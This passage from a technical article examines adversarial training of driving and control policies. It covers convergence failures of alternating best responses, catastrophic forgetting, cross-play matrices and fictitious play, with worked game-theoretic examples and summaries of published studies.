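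The driver has no real choice in this example. State 1 costs it about 0.707, and the adversary decides whether play then moves to state 2, which costs 0.5 at every step for ever, or to state 3, which pays 0.5 for ever. If v starts at zero everywhere, both destinations look the same to the adversary. Suppose the algorithm breaks the tie in favour of state 3. After a fraction β of the proposed step, the squared error is about

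1 + 0.12β + 1.13β².

This is above the starting error of 1 for every positive β, so the search for an acceptable fraction never ends. The algorithm stalls rather than cycling between strategies, but its failure to reach the equilibrium still contradicts the published proof.

Badger and colleagues then built residual conditioned policy iteration, which does converge. It computes the same jump as Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak, then checks the largest entry of Tv − v. If this error is at most γ times its previous value, apart from a small numerical tolerance, the method accepts the jump. Otherwise, it either applies T a limited number of times to repair the new estimate or discards it and takes one step of value iteration. The error therefore falls to at most γ times its previous value in every round, which makes a cycle impossible. In the exit game, the error is 1 before and after the jump from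 0 to 10, so the version without repair steps rejects the jump, moves to v = 1 instead and reaches 5 in the seventh round.

The check adds little running time. On large random-access Markov games, the new method had a median running time of 2.3 seconds, the same as the unsafe original method, compared with 253 seconds for value iteration. On large inventory-control problems, the original method got stuck in a cycle of poor estimates.

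Winnicki and Srikant instead use lookahead, applying T repeatedly before choosing the new policies so that a poor estimate of the distant future counts for less. With exact evaluation, their convergence proof requires 30 steps of lookahead at γ = 0.9 and 529 at γ = 0.99. Bertsekas gives each player its own value table and has the players choose in turn, which also restores convergence but takes more memory.

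### What carries over to neural networks

All these algorithms use the exact transition probabilities and rewards, and they store a number for every state. A driving simulator has too many states for this and doesn't provide exact averages. Badger and colleagues restrict their results to known models and leave the relation to online learning for future work.

Training an adversary to convergence against a frozen driver approximates Hoffman and Karp's evaluation step. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also train a critic, a second network that estimates the return from each state. During the driver's turn in RARL, a critic would learn from drives against the frozen adversary, so its estimates would be based on Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's assumption that the adversary will never change.

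The improvement steps differ more. Both exact methods choose the driver's new actions by solving a game at each state, whereas RARL's driver optimises against one frozen adversary. In the gap game, which has no future rewards to estimate, both exact methods find the equilibrium mixture of 7/13 in one round, but exact best responses cycle. Hoffman and Karp's guarantee therefore does not extend to RARL, however long each adversary trains.

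A developer could still add a check that accepts a new driver only if its return against a newly trained adversary has not fallen. In the gap game, this rule would stop the loop without reaching the equilibrium. The driver would stay at the long gap, with a guarantee of 0.3 instead of 0.531.

### Alternation can destabilise a controlled system

For one family of continuous control problems, there are proofs about policy-gradient alternation itself. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied linear systems with quadratic cost. The state x might be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. In their one-dimensional example it changes according to

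next x = 2.7x − 0.45u − 0.15w,

where u is the controller's action and w the adversary's disturbance. The controller minimises, and the adversary maximises, the sum over time of

x² + u² − 2.0736w².

The last term penalizes the adversary for using force. The policies are u = −Kx and w = −Lx, each set by a single number, so each step multiplies x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. At the equilibrium, K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834, and the factor is about 0.36. In this family every stationary point of the cost is an equilibrium, so bad local optima can't explain a failure.

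Two failures still occur. With K = −4.6 and no disturbance, the factor is 0.63, so the controller works well on its own. But on its turn, the adversary can keep raising the cost by increasing L. No finite L maximizes the cost, and once L passes about 2.47, the factor exceeds 1 and x grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues found that the adversary's updates entered the unstable region even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

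Starting with a stronger controller, K = −6.6, avoids this problem. The adversary now has a best response, L = −2.56, and the system stays stable. The updates fail when the controller then trains against that frozen adversary. Because the adversary's force is proportional to x, a larger deviation increases the penalty on that force, which the cost function subtracts from the controller's cost. Unlike an adversary that could respond, the frozen one can't stop incurring this penalty, so the controller can lower its cost without limit by letting x grow. Its updates move K towards about −2.92, where the system becomes unstable.

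In both failures, one side optimises too far against a fixed opponent, and instead of cycling, the pair leaves the region where the cost is meaningful.

Zhang and colleagues fix the alternating scheme by training the adversary to its best response before every controller update, from a stabilising start such as L = 0. The controller then takes one small natural-gradient step, which is a gradient step rescaled by how often the system visits each state. They prove that K converges to the equilibrium, with an error proportional to 1/N after N controller updates, and that the system remains stable throughout.

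The proof requires a robustly stabilising initial controller, meaning one that keeps the system stable and leaves the worst-case adversary with a finite optimum. Equivalently, the system's H∞ norm must be below 1. This norm is how strongly the system amplifies a disturbance at the worst frequency, in units set by the cost function. In the example it is 1.33 for K = −4.6, 0.95 for K = −6.6 and 0.75 at the equilibrium. When Zhang and colleagues started from −4.6 and first adjusted K to bring the norm below 1, even single alternating updates converged. With other numbers of adversary updates, training sometimes failed to converge even from a robustly stabilising start.

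This matters when choosing a starting policy for the driver. Ma and colleagues and Niu and colleagues both began with a driver trained without an adversary, which corresponds more closely to K = −4.6 than to K = −6.6. The proof also supports using many adversary updates per driver update, whereas Niu and colleagues got their lowest crash rate with more driver updates than adversary updates. The comparison is limited because traffic is not linear, a simulated drive ends at a crash, and designers usually cap what the adversary can do.

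### The convergence theorem for ADV-0

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* proves a convergence theorem for an idealised version of ADV-0, the driving method in which a trajectory generator keeps adapting to the driver. If inner optimisation and policy improvement are both exact, the updates converge to a unique fixed point, which the paper identifies as a Nash equilibrium.

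The idealised game differs from the one in RARL by a penalty. Let G be the adversary's distribution over trajectories and G_ref a frozen generator trained on recorded traffic. The adversary minimises

driver's return + τ · KL(G ‖ G_ref),

with the penalty discounted and summed over the drive. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far G departs from natural traffic, and τ sets the price. For a fixed driver π, the adversary then has exactly one best response. It gives a trajectory Y a probability proportional to

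G_ref(Y) · exp(−J(π, Y)/τ).

Suppose a harmless trajectory has a 99% probability in natural traffic and gives the driver a return of 50, while a cut-in has a 1% probability and gives a return of 20. The adversary's best response raises the probability of the cut-in to about 17% at τ = 10 and 80% at τ = 5. As the driver changes, these probabilities change smoothly, so the adversary doesn't jump from one attack to another.

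The theorem then defines a robust backup, a penalised counterpart of T:

new v(s) = max over a of min over G of [ r(s, a) + γ · (average next v) + τ · KL(G ‖ G_ref) ].

This is a γ-contraction because changing v by at most d changes the bracket by at most γd, and neither the minimum nor the maximum can enlarge the difference. Repeated backups therefore converge to one set of values, but other procedures need their own convergence proof. T is a γ-contraction even without a penalty, and Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method still loops on it.

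Calling the fixed point a Nash equilibrium is also problematic, because the backup maximises over single actions and takes a separate minimum for each. In effect, the adversary sees the driver's action before it responds. This gives too low a value in games where the driver should randomise. In the gap game with τ = 0.1 and both attacks equally likely in natural traffic, the backup selects the long gap and gives a value of 0.37, while the equilibrium value of the same penalised game is 0.53. The appendix invokes a minimax theorem for randomising drivers, but the backup it then analyses still takes a separate minimum for each action.

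Exact inner optimisation requires the adversary to reach its best response in every round, but the implemented adversary only resamples from a finite set of candidate trajectories drawn from its current generator. The paper acknowledges that this limits which attacks it can find. The adversary ranks candidates using a quick geometric estimate of the driver's return instead of full simulation. In a test with a driver that reacts to the attack, the estimate ranked 80% of pairs correctly. The driver's return was 29.9 under attacks selected using the estimate, compared with 27.6 under those selected using full simulation.

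Exact policy improvement is the premise furthest from practice, partly because neural networks learn imperfectly. The proof also has the driver improve against an adversary that responds afresh, as in Hoffman and Karp's method, whereas the implemented driver trains against the current adversary while it stays fixed. Training this way can loop even with the penalty. In the gap game with equally likely attacks, the updates loop for every τ below about 1.28 even when the driver always finds its exact best response and the adversary its exact penalised one. That threshold is larger than the whole range of scores in the game.

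Another difference, which the paper itself points out, is that the implemented driver's reward leaves out the penalty term. If the adversary chooses its trajectory from the opening scene alone, as the implemented one does, the term is a constant for the driver and leaving it out changes nothing. In the theorem's game, the penalty applies at every state the drive reaches, so the term would reward the driver for steering into states where the adversary has to behave unnaturally. The quadratic cost in the linear example gave the controller the same perverse incentive. Leaving the term out is probably right for driving, but the two sides are then no longer playing the theorem's game.

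According to the paper, the implementation fits its second theorem better. That theorem bounds the driver's return in real traffic from below by

return against the adversary − [γ√2/(1 − γ)] · V_max · √KL,

where V_max is the largest possible return. It assumes that the reference generator closely reproduces real traffic. The paper reports a KL drift of 0.27 after two million training steps. If that is the divergence in the formula, the subtracted term at γ = 0.9 is already 6.6 times V_max. No return can be lower than −V_max, so the bound gives no information at that distance from natural traffic. It becomes useful only if the adversary stays very close to the reference generator.

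The best evidence that ADV-0 trains stably is therefore experimental. None of its five runs of two million steps diverged, but neither did any run of the two comparison methods, one of which used a fixed generator. These results rule out a collapse in those runs, but not a slow cycle. The theorem justifies treating the penalised game as a well-defined target and gives a reason to keep the adversary near natural traffic, but it doesn't show that the last driver from a real run is close to an equilibrium or that the run has stopped cycling. Supporting either claim would require tests against newly trained adversaries and a cross-play matrix of checkpoints.

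## Forgetting and how it differs from cycling

A driving policy that survived hard braking in round 3 may crash under it in round 8. In the gap game, this happens because the right response to a cut-in is the wrong response to braking, so no policy could have done well against both. Forgetting is when one policy could have handled both attacks, but training erased one of the skills. More practice on the old attack fixes forgetting, but in the gap game it only replaces one weakness with the other.

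A driver can forget how to handle earlier adversaries or how to drive in ordinary traffic. Researchers often use the term "catastrophic forgetting" only for the second problem. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, for example, applies it to a driver so specialised in rare dangers that it fails in normal conditions. Forgetting earlier adversaries is easier to miss, because most teams test in ordinary traffic and few retest the driver against old adversaries.

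### How new training overwrites an old skill

Each policy-gradient update averages over recent drives, so a situation that doesn't occur in them contributes nothing to the gradient. The driver's behaviour in that situation can still change, because the network uses the same weights in every situation, and nothing in the gradient corrects the change. McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in 1989 as catastrophic interference.

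Two weights are enough to produce it. Suppose a driver brakes with force

w₁ · (a car is close ahead) + w₂ · (that car is pulling away),

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if not. The right force is 1 when a close car is not pulling away, and 0 when it is. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 get both cases right.

A driver that has trained only with cars that don't pull away will have learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Suppose it then trains by gradient descent on the squared error, using only cars that do pull away. Both brackets equal 1, so both weights receive the same gradient and fall together until they sum to zero, at 0.5 and −0.5. The driver now handles the new case perfectly but brakes at half force in the old one. If the data had included both cases, the gradient from the old case would have pushed w₁ back up, and the weights would have reached 1 and −1.

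If training keeps alternating between the two cases, the damage to the old one halves each time, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, though such a decline isn't guaranteed in deep networks. In the gap game, by contrast, the driver's score against braking falls by the same 0.8 in every cycle.

### The joint-training test

Suppose a driver once scored a against an old adversary and now scores only c, while it scores b against the new one. Let K be the highest score against the old adversary that any policy can reach while still scoring at least b against the new one. The fall then splits into two parts:

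a − c = (a − K) + (K − c).

The game makes a loss of a − K unavoidable, and the remaining loss, K − c, is due to forgetting. If K is higher than a, the whole loss is due to forgetting. The same test covers both kinds of forgetting because ordinary traffic can replace the old adversary.

Nobody can compute K exactly for a neural network, but joint training gives a lower bound. In joint training, one driver with the same sensors and network size as the original trains on a mixture of drives against both frozen adversaries, and is then scored against each. If it reaches both a and b, the earlier loss was forgetting.

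A failed attempt to train a joint driver is weaker evidence, because the training may have been too short or the mix of adversaries badly balanced. Before concluding that the game forced the change, a developer should give the joint driver at least as much experience as two specialists would get, vary the share of each adversary, and repeat the run from several random starts. If a larger network then succeeds, the original lacked capacity.

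In the gap game, a is 0.9, b is 0.8 and c is 0.1. Only a driver that always keeps the short gap scores 0.8 against cut-ins, so K is also 0.1, and the whole fall from a to c was unavoidable at that score. Joint training on an equal mixture would settle on the long gap, which averages 0.6 compared with 0.45 for the short one, and the score against cut-ins would drop to 0.3. Whatever probabilities a driver gives the two gaps, it falls short of at least one of its two earlier scores by about 0.31 or more.

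The conclusion changes if the driver can recognise attacks in time to react. If it recognises half of them, the short default still scores 0.8 against cut-ins and, as calculated earlier, 0.5 against braking. If the driver then scores only 0.1 against braking, it has lost 0.8, of which 0.4 is due to the game and 0.4 to forgetting. If it could recognise every attack in time, K would be 0.9 and the whole loss would be due to forgetting.

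When the adversary switches from braking to another strategy and forces the driver to change, the change is part of a cycle only if the adversary later returns to braking. Otherwise, the driver has simply adapted to the adversary's new strategy.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix shows where losses in performance have occurred. The developer saves both policies after every round, then runs every saved driver against every saved adversary with learning switched off. An extra column is worth adding to test each driver in ordinary traffic. With that column, ten rounds at 500 drives per cell require 55,000 drives, and a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02.

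The three matrices below contain invented rates of safe finishes. Driver D1 trained against adversary A1, then A2 trained against D1, then D2 against A2, and so on. The diagonal therefore gives each driver's rate at the end of its turn, and the cell to the right gives its rate after the adversary has responded.

Progress:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
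| D2 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| D3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| D4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Cycling:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| D2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| D3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| D4 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Forgetting:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Ordinary traffic |
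|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| D2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| D3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| D4 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the driving policy is making progress, scores rise from top to bottom in every adversary's column. Cycling produces a chequerboard pattern. When the policy is forgetting, scores decrease leftward from the diagonal and are lowest against the oldest adversary.

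However, the pattern alone can mislead. Four rounds of a ten-round cycle may look like the forgetting matrix because the old strategies haven't returned yet. Forgetting can also produce a chequerboard. If a driver forgets how to handle braking while it trains against cut-ins, the adversary can gain by returning to braking, and the driver then forgets how to handle cut-ins. Training one driver jointly against A1 and A2 separates the two explanations. A score of 0.80 against both shows that forgetting caused the chequerboard, while a driver that can't get beyond about 0.60 against both suggests that the game itself is the cause.

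If any saved driver in the matrix matches both the old score against the old adversary and the current score against the new one, a single policy can achieve both, and no further training is needed to show it.

### What training curves and ratings hide

The training log contains only the diagonal and the cells just to its right. Those values are 0.80, 0.40, 0.80, 0.40 and so on in all three matrices, so the runs can't be told apart by their reward curves.

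A single skill rating works a little better. If each driver's rating is its average score against the four adversaries, the ratings are 0.43, 0.59, 0.74 and 0.88 under progress, 0.60 for every driver under cycling, and 0.50, 0.55, 0.56 and 0.56 under forgetting. Both failures look like a plateau. The forgetting run appears to improve slightly, although D4 scores half as much as D1 against A1 and has the worst record in ordinary traffic.

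Researchers in evolutionary computing encountered this problem in the 1990s and called it the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must run to stay in place. When two populations adapt to each other, their scores against each other can stay flat while both improve. In 1995 Cliff and Miller proposed testing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations and plotting the results as an image. These plots correspond to the lower-left half of a cross-play matrix.

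Simione and Nolfi (2019) distinguish local progress (against current opponents), historical progress (against earlier ones) and global progress (against new ones). In the competitive evolution experiments they review, the most common result is a cycle in which similar strategies disappear and return. A cross-play matrix can show historical progress, but measuring global progress requires opponents from outside the run.

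In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) alternated between training KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, and training an adversary for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the latest adversary and the rest were against itself. Given at least 16 visits (a measure of how much it searches before each move), each version of KataGo typically beat the adversary it had just trained against and all earlier ones. The adversaries also beat earlier versions of KataGo. This is the progress pattern. Tseng and colleagues attribute KataGo's continued success against earlier adversaries to a training window long enough to hold games from every earlier round. Yet a separately trained adversary, with less than 5% of KataGo's training compute, won 81% of its games against the final version at 512 visits.

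The diagonal of their matrix made the versions from rounds 5, 6 and 8 look more robust than they were. The adversaries trained against those versions won relatively few games, but the round 9 adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

### Tuning against one adversary

Gleave and colleagues reported an early case of forgetting in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). In one of their games, a simulated humanoid robot tries to run past a blocker to a finish line. They froze a trained runner and trained an adversarial blocker against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. The adversary never stood up, but it won 87% of games, compared with 48% for a normal blocker, because its movements on the ground disrupted the runner's behavior.

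In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020), tuning the runner against the adversary alone cut the adversary's wins to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the normal blocker. The team also tuned a runner on both, with the adversary in half of the episodes and a normal opponent in the other half. Against this runner, the adversary again won about 10% of games, while the normal blocker won 57%.

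Tuning on both, in effect a joint-training test, shows that one runner can resist the adversary and keep most of its normal skill, so most of what the other runner lost was forgetting. The rise from 48% to 57% could reflect a real trade-off or incomplete training.

The jointly tuned runner, which could see its opponent, did fairly well against both the adversary and the normal blocker, which suggests that the game doesn't force a choice between them. Another runner in the same game couldn't see its opponent, and it won 99% of games against the adversary but lost 78% against the normal blocker. The test is needed because comparing only this runner with the original could lead readers to think that such a choice is unavoidable.

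The tuned runner remained exploitable, though. When the team repeated the attack on it, they got a new adversary that won by tripping the runner.

### Three schedules on a wind farm

Few experiments compare training schedules by cross-play on the same task. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (Quick, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) does so outside driving, with two simulated turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine's wake slows the wind at the rear one, so the controller turns the turbines slightly to steer the wake away. Its reward is the power gained or lost relative to a baseline without steering. The adversary falsifies sensor readings within fixed limits, such as 10° for wind direction, and receives the opposite reward.

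Each schedule gave the learners 250,000 time steps per round:

- In the arms race, each controller trained only against the latest adversary.
- In "synthetic self-play", each controller trained against all earlier adversaries plus ordinary random sensor noise, with one drawn at random for each episode.
- In self-play, the controller and the adversary learned at the same time.

Quick and colleagues then ran every controller against every adversary from its own schedule, as well as with clean sensors and with random noise. Each pairing used the same five wind conditions.

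Arms-race controllers generally got worse with clean sensors as the rounds went on. Their score was lowest at round 4 and recovered after round 6, although the round 9 controller again did badly. Training on all earlier adversaries gave the best clean-sensor score in nearly every round, but that score also fell after round 8. The pool of opponents included random noise but apparently not clean sensors, which may be why training against it didn't preserve performance with clean sensors.

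Quick and colleagues call the arms-race dip catastrophic forgetting. The recovery fits this description but doesn't prove it, since the controller may have regained its clean-sensor skill by losing something else. A later controller that matched the round 4 controller against its adversary and beat it with clean sensors would prove it. The recovery is also surprising, because the arms race never returned to clean sensors. It may have happened because the adversary's errors start at zero in each episode and can grow by only a tenth of their limit per step, so every episode begins with nearly accurate readings.

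A plateau in the self-play curve can be misleading. The controller's score against its current adversary levelled off, as it would at convergence, but at a level where the adversary dominated.

The arms race nevertheless produced the most robust controller. Quick and colleagues tested the strongest controllers and adversaries from each schedule against one another. In its worst case, the arms-race controller, from round 7, produced 7.9% more power than the baseline, whereas a controller trained only with random noise lost 39%. However, nobody trained a new adversary against the winner, and Quick and colleagues warn that different random seeds would almost certainly change the results. The study therefore supports the claim that ordinary skill can disappear and return within a few rounds more strongly than the claim that an arms race is the best schedule.

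### Ordinary traffic in driving experiments

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (SAGE) tries to prevent forgetting by controlling how often the driver meets an adversary. The share of adversarial drives rises from 10% to 90% by the middle of training, so at least a tenth of drives remain ordinary and keep contributing to the gradient. SAGE also makes the attacks more aggressive over time by blending the network weights of two trajectory generators, one tuned mainly for collisions and the other mainly for realism.

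The researchers trained drivers on 300 recorded Waymo scenes in the MetaDrive simulator and tested them on 70 others. They compared training with SAGE to training on recorded traffic alone, training against a rule-based adversary, and training against CAT, an earlier method that picks the trajectory most likely to hit the driver. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports a similar comparison for ADV-0, but averages the results over six learning algorithms instead of using one. All results below are for recorded traffic without an adversary.

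| Training | SAGE study: reward | SAGE study: collision rate | SAGE study: average speed | ADV-0 study: reward | ADV-0 study: crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 50.16 | 23% | 9.03 | 42.93 | 20.9% |
| CAT | 46.81 | 18% | 7.21 | 46.52 | 18.3% |
| Rule-based or heuristic adversary | 44.61 | 13% | 6.00 | 42.75 | 20.1% |
| The study's own method | 51.99 | 16% | 9.27 | 49.56 | 15.9% |

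In the SAGE study, drivers trained with CAT or the rule-based adversary earned less reward in ordinary traffic than the driver trained without an adversary, but they collided less often. They drove more slowly and completed 67% and 63% of their routes, respectively, compared with 72%. This looks more like excessive caution than an inability to avoid other cars.

CAT's attacks didn't force this loss, since the SAGE driver did about as well against them without the extra caution. In scenes generated by CAT, the SAGE driver collided 30.7% of the time and the CAT driver 29.8%, a difference well within the spread between runs. The SAGE driver also completed slightly more of its route in those scenes, and in ordinary traffic it completed 77%, ten points more than the CAT driver. It is less certain whether the CAT driver forgot anything, because showing that would take an earlier checkpoint that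 had the skill, and these scores come only from drivers that had finished training.

The ADV-0 study found the opposite effect for CAT, whose drivers earned more reward in ordinary traffic than drivers trained on recorded traffic alone. Adversarial training therefore doesn't always reduce skill in ordinary traffic. The evidence that SAGE improves that skill is weaker than it looks from the averages, which differed by only 1.83, while the reward of the driver trained on recorded traffic varied by 5.32 either way. The SAGE study also never tested its method without the gradual schedule, so how much the ordinary drives contributed is unknown.

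The RARL driver in Niu and colleagues' highway experiment is stronger evidence of a loss. It had learned to handle ordinary traffic before it met an adversary, and afterwards it crashed in ordinary traffic far more often than the driver trained without an adversary. No one ran a joint-training test, so it is unknown how much of the loss was forgetting and how much was a forced trade-off.

A shortage of ordinary drives is one possible cause of such losses. Another is the caution that policies learn from unsolvable attacks. Mei and colleagues also blame this caution for lower route completion and efficiency in normal traffic. One could test this by keeping the share of ordinary drives fixed and replacing only the unsolvable attacks. If performance on ordinary drives recovers, the unsolvable attacks caused the loss.

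Mei and colleagues' own method, AlignADV, improved collision and route completion rates in both normal and adversarial traffic, and needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with. It changes both the attacks and the choice of training scenes, so these results don't show how much each change contributed. To choose scenes, AlignADV predicts the current driver's chance of success in each one without simulating it, and favours those that expose present weaknesses. In principle this also guards against forgetting, because an old scene would return to training if the driver's predicted chance of success in it fell.

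### Penalties for leaving an earlier policy

Another approach is to penalise the driver for moving away from an earlier version of itself. A common form adds the following term to the training loss:

β · average over states s of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_ref(·|s) ).

Here π_ref is a frozen reference policy, β sets the penalty's strength, and KL is the same divergence as in ADV-0's penalty. ARC uses a penalty with the same purpose to keep its driver close to one trained by imitation. The reason, according to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022), is that driving is only partly competitive, so the best policy against adversaries may do badly among regular road users.

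How well the penalty protects an old skill depends on the states over which it is averaged. Suppose the two-weight driver again starts from 1 and 0, and the penalty is the squared change in its braking force. If the penalty covers the old case, in which the close car is not pulling away, training reaches the ideal weights of 1 and −1. If it covers only the new case and β = 1, training stops at 0.75 and −0.25. The driver then brakes with force 0.75 instead of 1 in the old case, and 0.5 instead of 0 in the new one. In alternating training, the available states come from drives against the current adversary unless the developer stores or recreates older ones. With only current states, the penalty may slow new learning without fully protecting the old skill.

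A penalty also can't protect skills that the reference never had. A reference saved before adversarial training can preserve ordinary driving, but it doesn't protect what the driver learned against the round 3 adversary and may pull the driver back towards its old weaknesses. Updating the reference every round would include the newer skills, but the penalty would then limit only the change within each round, and small changes can add up over fifty rounds.

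Nor can a penalty preserve two scores that no single policy can reach. Suppose the reference driver in the gap game chooses the long gap 99% of the time, and the new driver trains against cut-ins. With the KL penalty, its best policy gives each gap a probability proportional to

π_ref(gap) · exp(score/β).

At β = 0.5, the driver chooses the short gap only 2.7% of the time and scores 0.88 against braking and 0.31 against cut-ins. At β = 0.1, it chooses the short gap 60% of the time and scores 0.42 against braking and 0.60 against cut-ins. Changing β improves the score against one attack but lowers it against the other, and no setting achieves both 0.9 against braking and 0.8 against cut-ins.

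## Fictitious play and training against past opponents

A penalty on change protects an old skill only in the states that the training data still cover. Training the driver against its past opponents keeps the states where it needs that skill in the data. The oldest procedure of this kind is fictitious play, which George Brown published in 1951 as a way to compute the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. In every round, each player counts how often its opponent has made each choice so far, treats those frequencies as the opponent's strategy, and plays the best response to it. If an adversary has braked hard in three rounds and cut in once, the driver plays the best response to an adversary that brakes hard 75% of the time and cuts in 25% of the time.

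Modern textbooks usually have both players in fictitious play choose at once. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that in Brown's own version, one player moves first and the other counts that move before replying. The example below follows Brown's version because it is alternating training with a memory of past moves.

### The gap game with a memory

In the gap game, the driver does better with a long gap if more than 5/13 of the adversary's past attacks were hard braking. The adversary does better with hard braking if fewer than 7/13 of the driver's past gaps were long. Play again starts with a long gap and a braking adversary, and the adversary moves first in each later round.

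| Round | Adversary | Driver | Share of braking so far | Share of long gaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brakes | long | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | cuts in | long | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | cuts in | short | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | cuts in | short | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | brakes | long | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 6 | cuts in | short | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 7 | brakes | long | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 8 | cuts in | short | 0.38 | 0.50 |

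Both sides keep switching, as they did in the four-step loop, but the share of rounds in which the adversary brakes approaches its equilibrium value of 5/13 (0.385), and the share in which the driver keeps the long gap approaches 7/13 (0.538). After 13 rounds, the adversary has braked five times and the driver has kept the long gap seven times, so both shares exactly match the equilibrium. This count assumes that the driver keeps the long gap when its options tie in round 13. If the adversary brakes when its own options tie in round 14, the same 13 rounds repeat indefinitely, and each repetition moves the shares less. After 1,000 rounds, both shares are within 0.001 of their equilibrium values.

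The latest driver still guarantees only 0.3 or 0.1. Drawing at random from the first eight drivers guarantees 0.5, and drawing from the first 13 guarantees the full 0.531.

Responding to a mixture also finds policies that alternating best responses miss. One example is the emptier lane, which scores 0.55 against either attack. If the driver has that option in fictitious play, it chooses the emptier lane in round 5, because 40% of the attacks so far have been braking, and against that mixture the long gap scores only 0.54 and the short gap 0.52.

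Training against past opponents also reduces non-stationarity. In round 100, the adversary's newest choice makes up 1% of what the driver responds to, compared with 100% in RARL.

### How fast the averages converge

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies. Whatever the starting choices, the frequencies with which the players have chosen each strategy converge to the set of equilibria. The theorem does not guarantee anything about the players' current choices.

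*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes a rock-paper-scissors player who starts with rock and plays it once, then paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times, and so on. Each run is two rounds longer than the last but makes up a shrinking share of the history, so the player's average strategy settles even though the current move keeps changing. Someone who watched only the latest checkpoint would see the same move repeated for longer and longer periods and might mistake one of these runs for convergence.

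The usual measure of progress is the duality gap, which is the sum of the two sides' exploitabilities. For a table with m rows and n columns, Robinson's argument bounds the gap after t rounds by a constant times

t^(−1/(m + n − 2)).

For the gap game the exponent is −1/2, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. For a ten-by-ten game it is −1/18, so halving the bound takes about 262,000 times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) for tables of any size.

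The conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan gave the first counterexample in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014), but it needed a tie-breaking rule designed to slow convergence. Wang avoided the need for such a rule with a ten-by-ten game that has no ties after the first move and converges at t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no fixed power of t holds for all games. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they construct a game with (k + 1)² − 5 options per side in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), and they checked the construction in the proof language Lean. With 76 options per side, k is 8 and halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. Karlin's rate holds for some families, including generalised rock-paper-scissors games under certain starting and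 tie-breaking conditions, but nobody has a general rule for which games it holds for.

For driving, the early rounds matter more than these limits, because one round can mean a complete training run in a simulator and a developer gets dozens of rounds rather than millions. Even at Karlin's rate, going from 10 rounds to 40 only halves the gap.

### Shapley's cycle and rewards for realism

Robinson's theorem needs the zero-sum condition. In 1964 Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, published a game without it in which fictitious play cycles for ever. In one common version, both players choose A, B or C, and the letters form a circle in which A follows C. The rewards depend on where the second player's choice lies relative to the first player's:

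| Second player's choice | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| The same letter | 0 | 0 |
| The next letter | 2 | 1 |
| The letter after that | 1 | 2 |

The first player starts at A and the second at B. The second player would get 2 instead of 1 by moving to C. Once it has played C often enough, the first player gains by moving to B, and then the second gains by moving to A. Play continues this way through all six pairs of different letters and returns to the start. If both players choose simultaneously and switch whenever there is a tie, the first five runs last 1, 2, 6, 15 and 39 rounds.

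Each run is about two and a half times as long as the one before. In rock-paper-scissors, the newest run becomes a negligible part of the history. Here, each run makes up about 60% of the history by the time it ends, so the averages keep changing with the choices and never settle. The two players share an interest in avoiding the same letter, and during the cycle their letters never match.

A driver and an adversary often share interests in the same way, because designers reward the adversary for realistic driving or penalise it for its own crashes. The theorem's conclusion still holds if the adversary minimises J(π, ν) − c(ν), where the realism bonus c depends only on the adversary's own choice. The driver can't influence c, so subtracting it from the driver's reward would leave every best response unchanged. Fictitious play therefore proceeds as it would in the zero-sum game with payoff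 J − c, to which Robinson's theorem applies.

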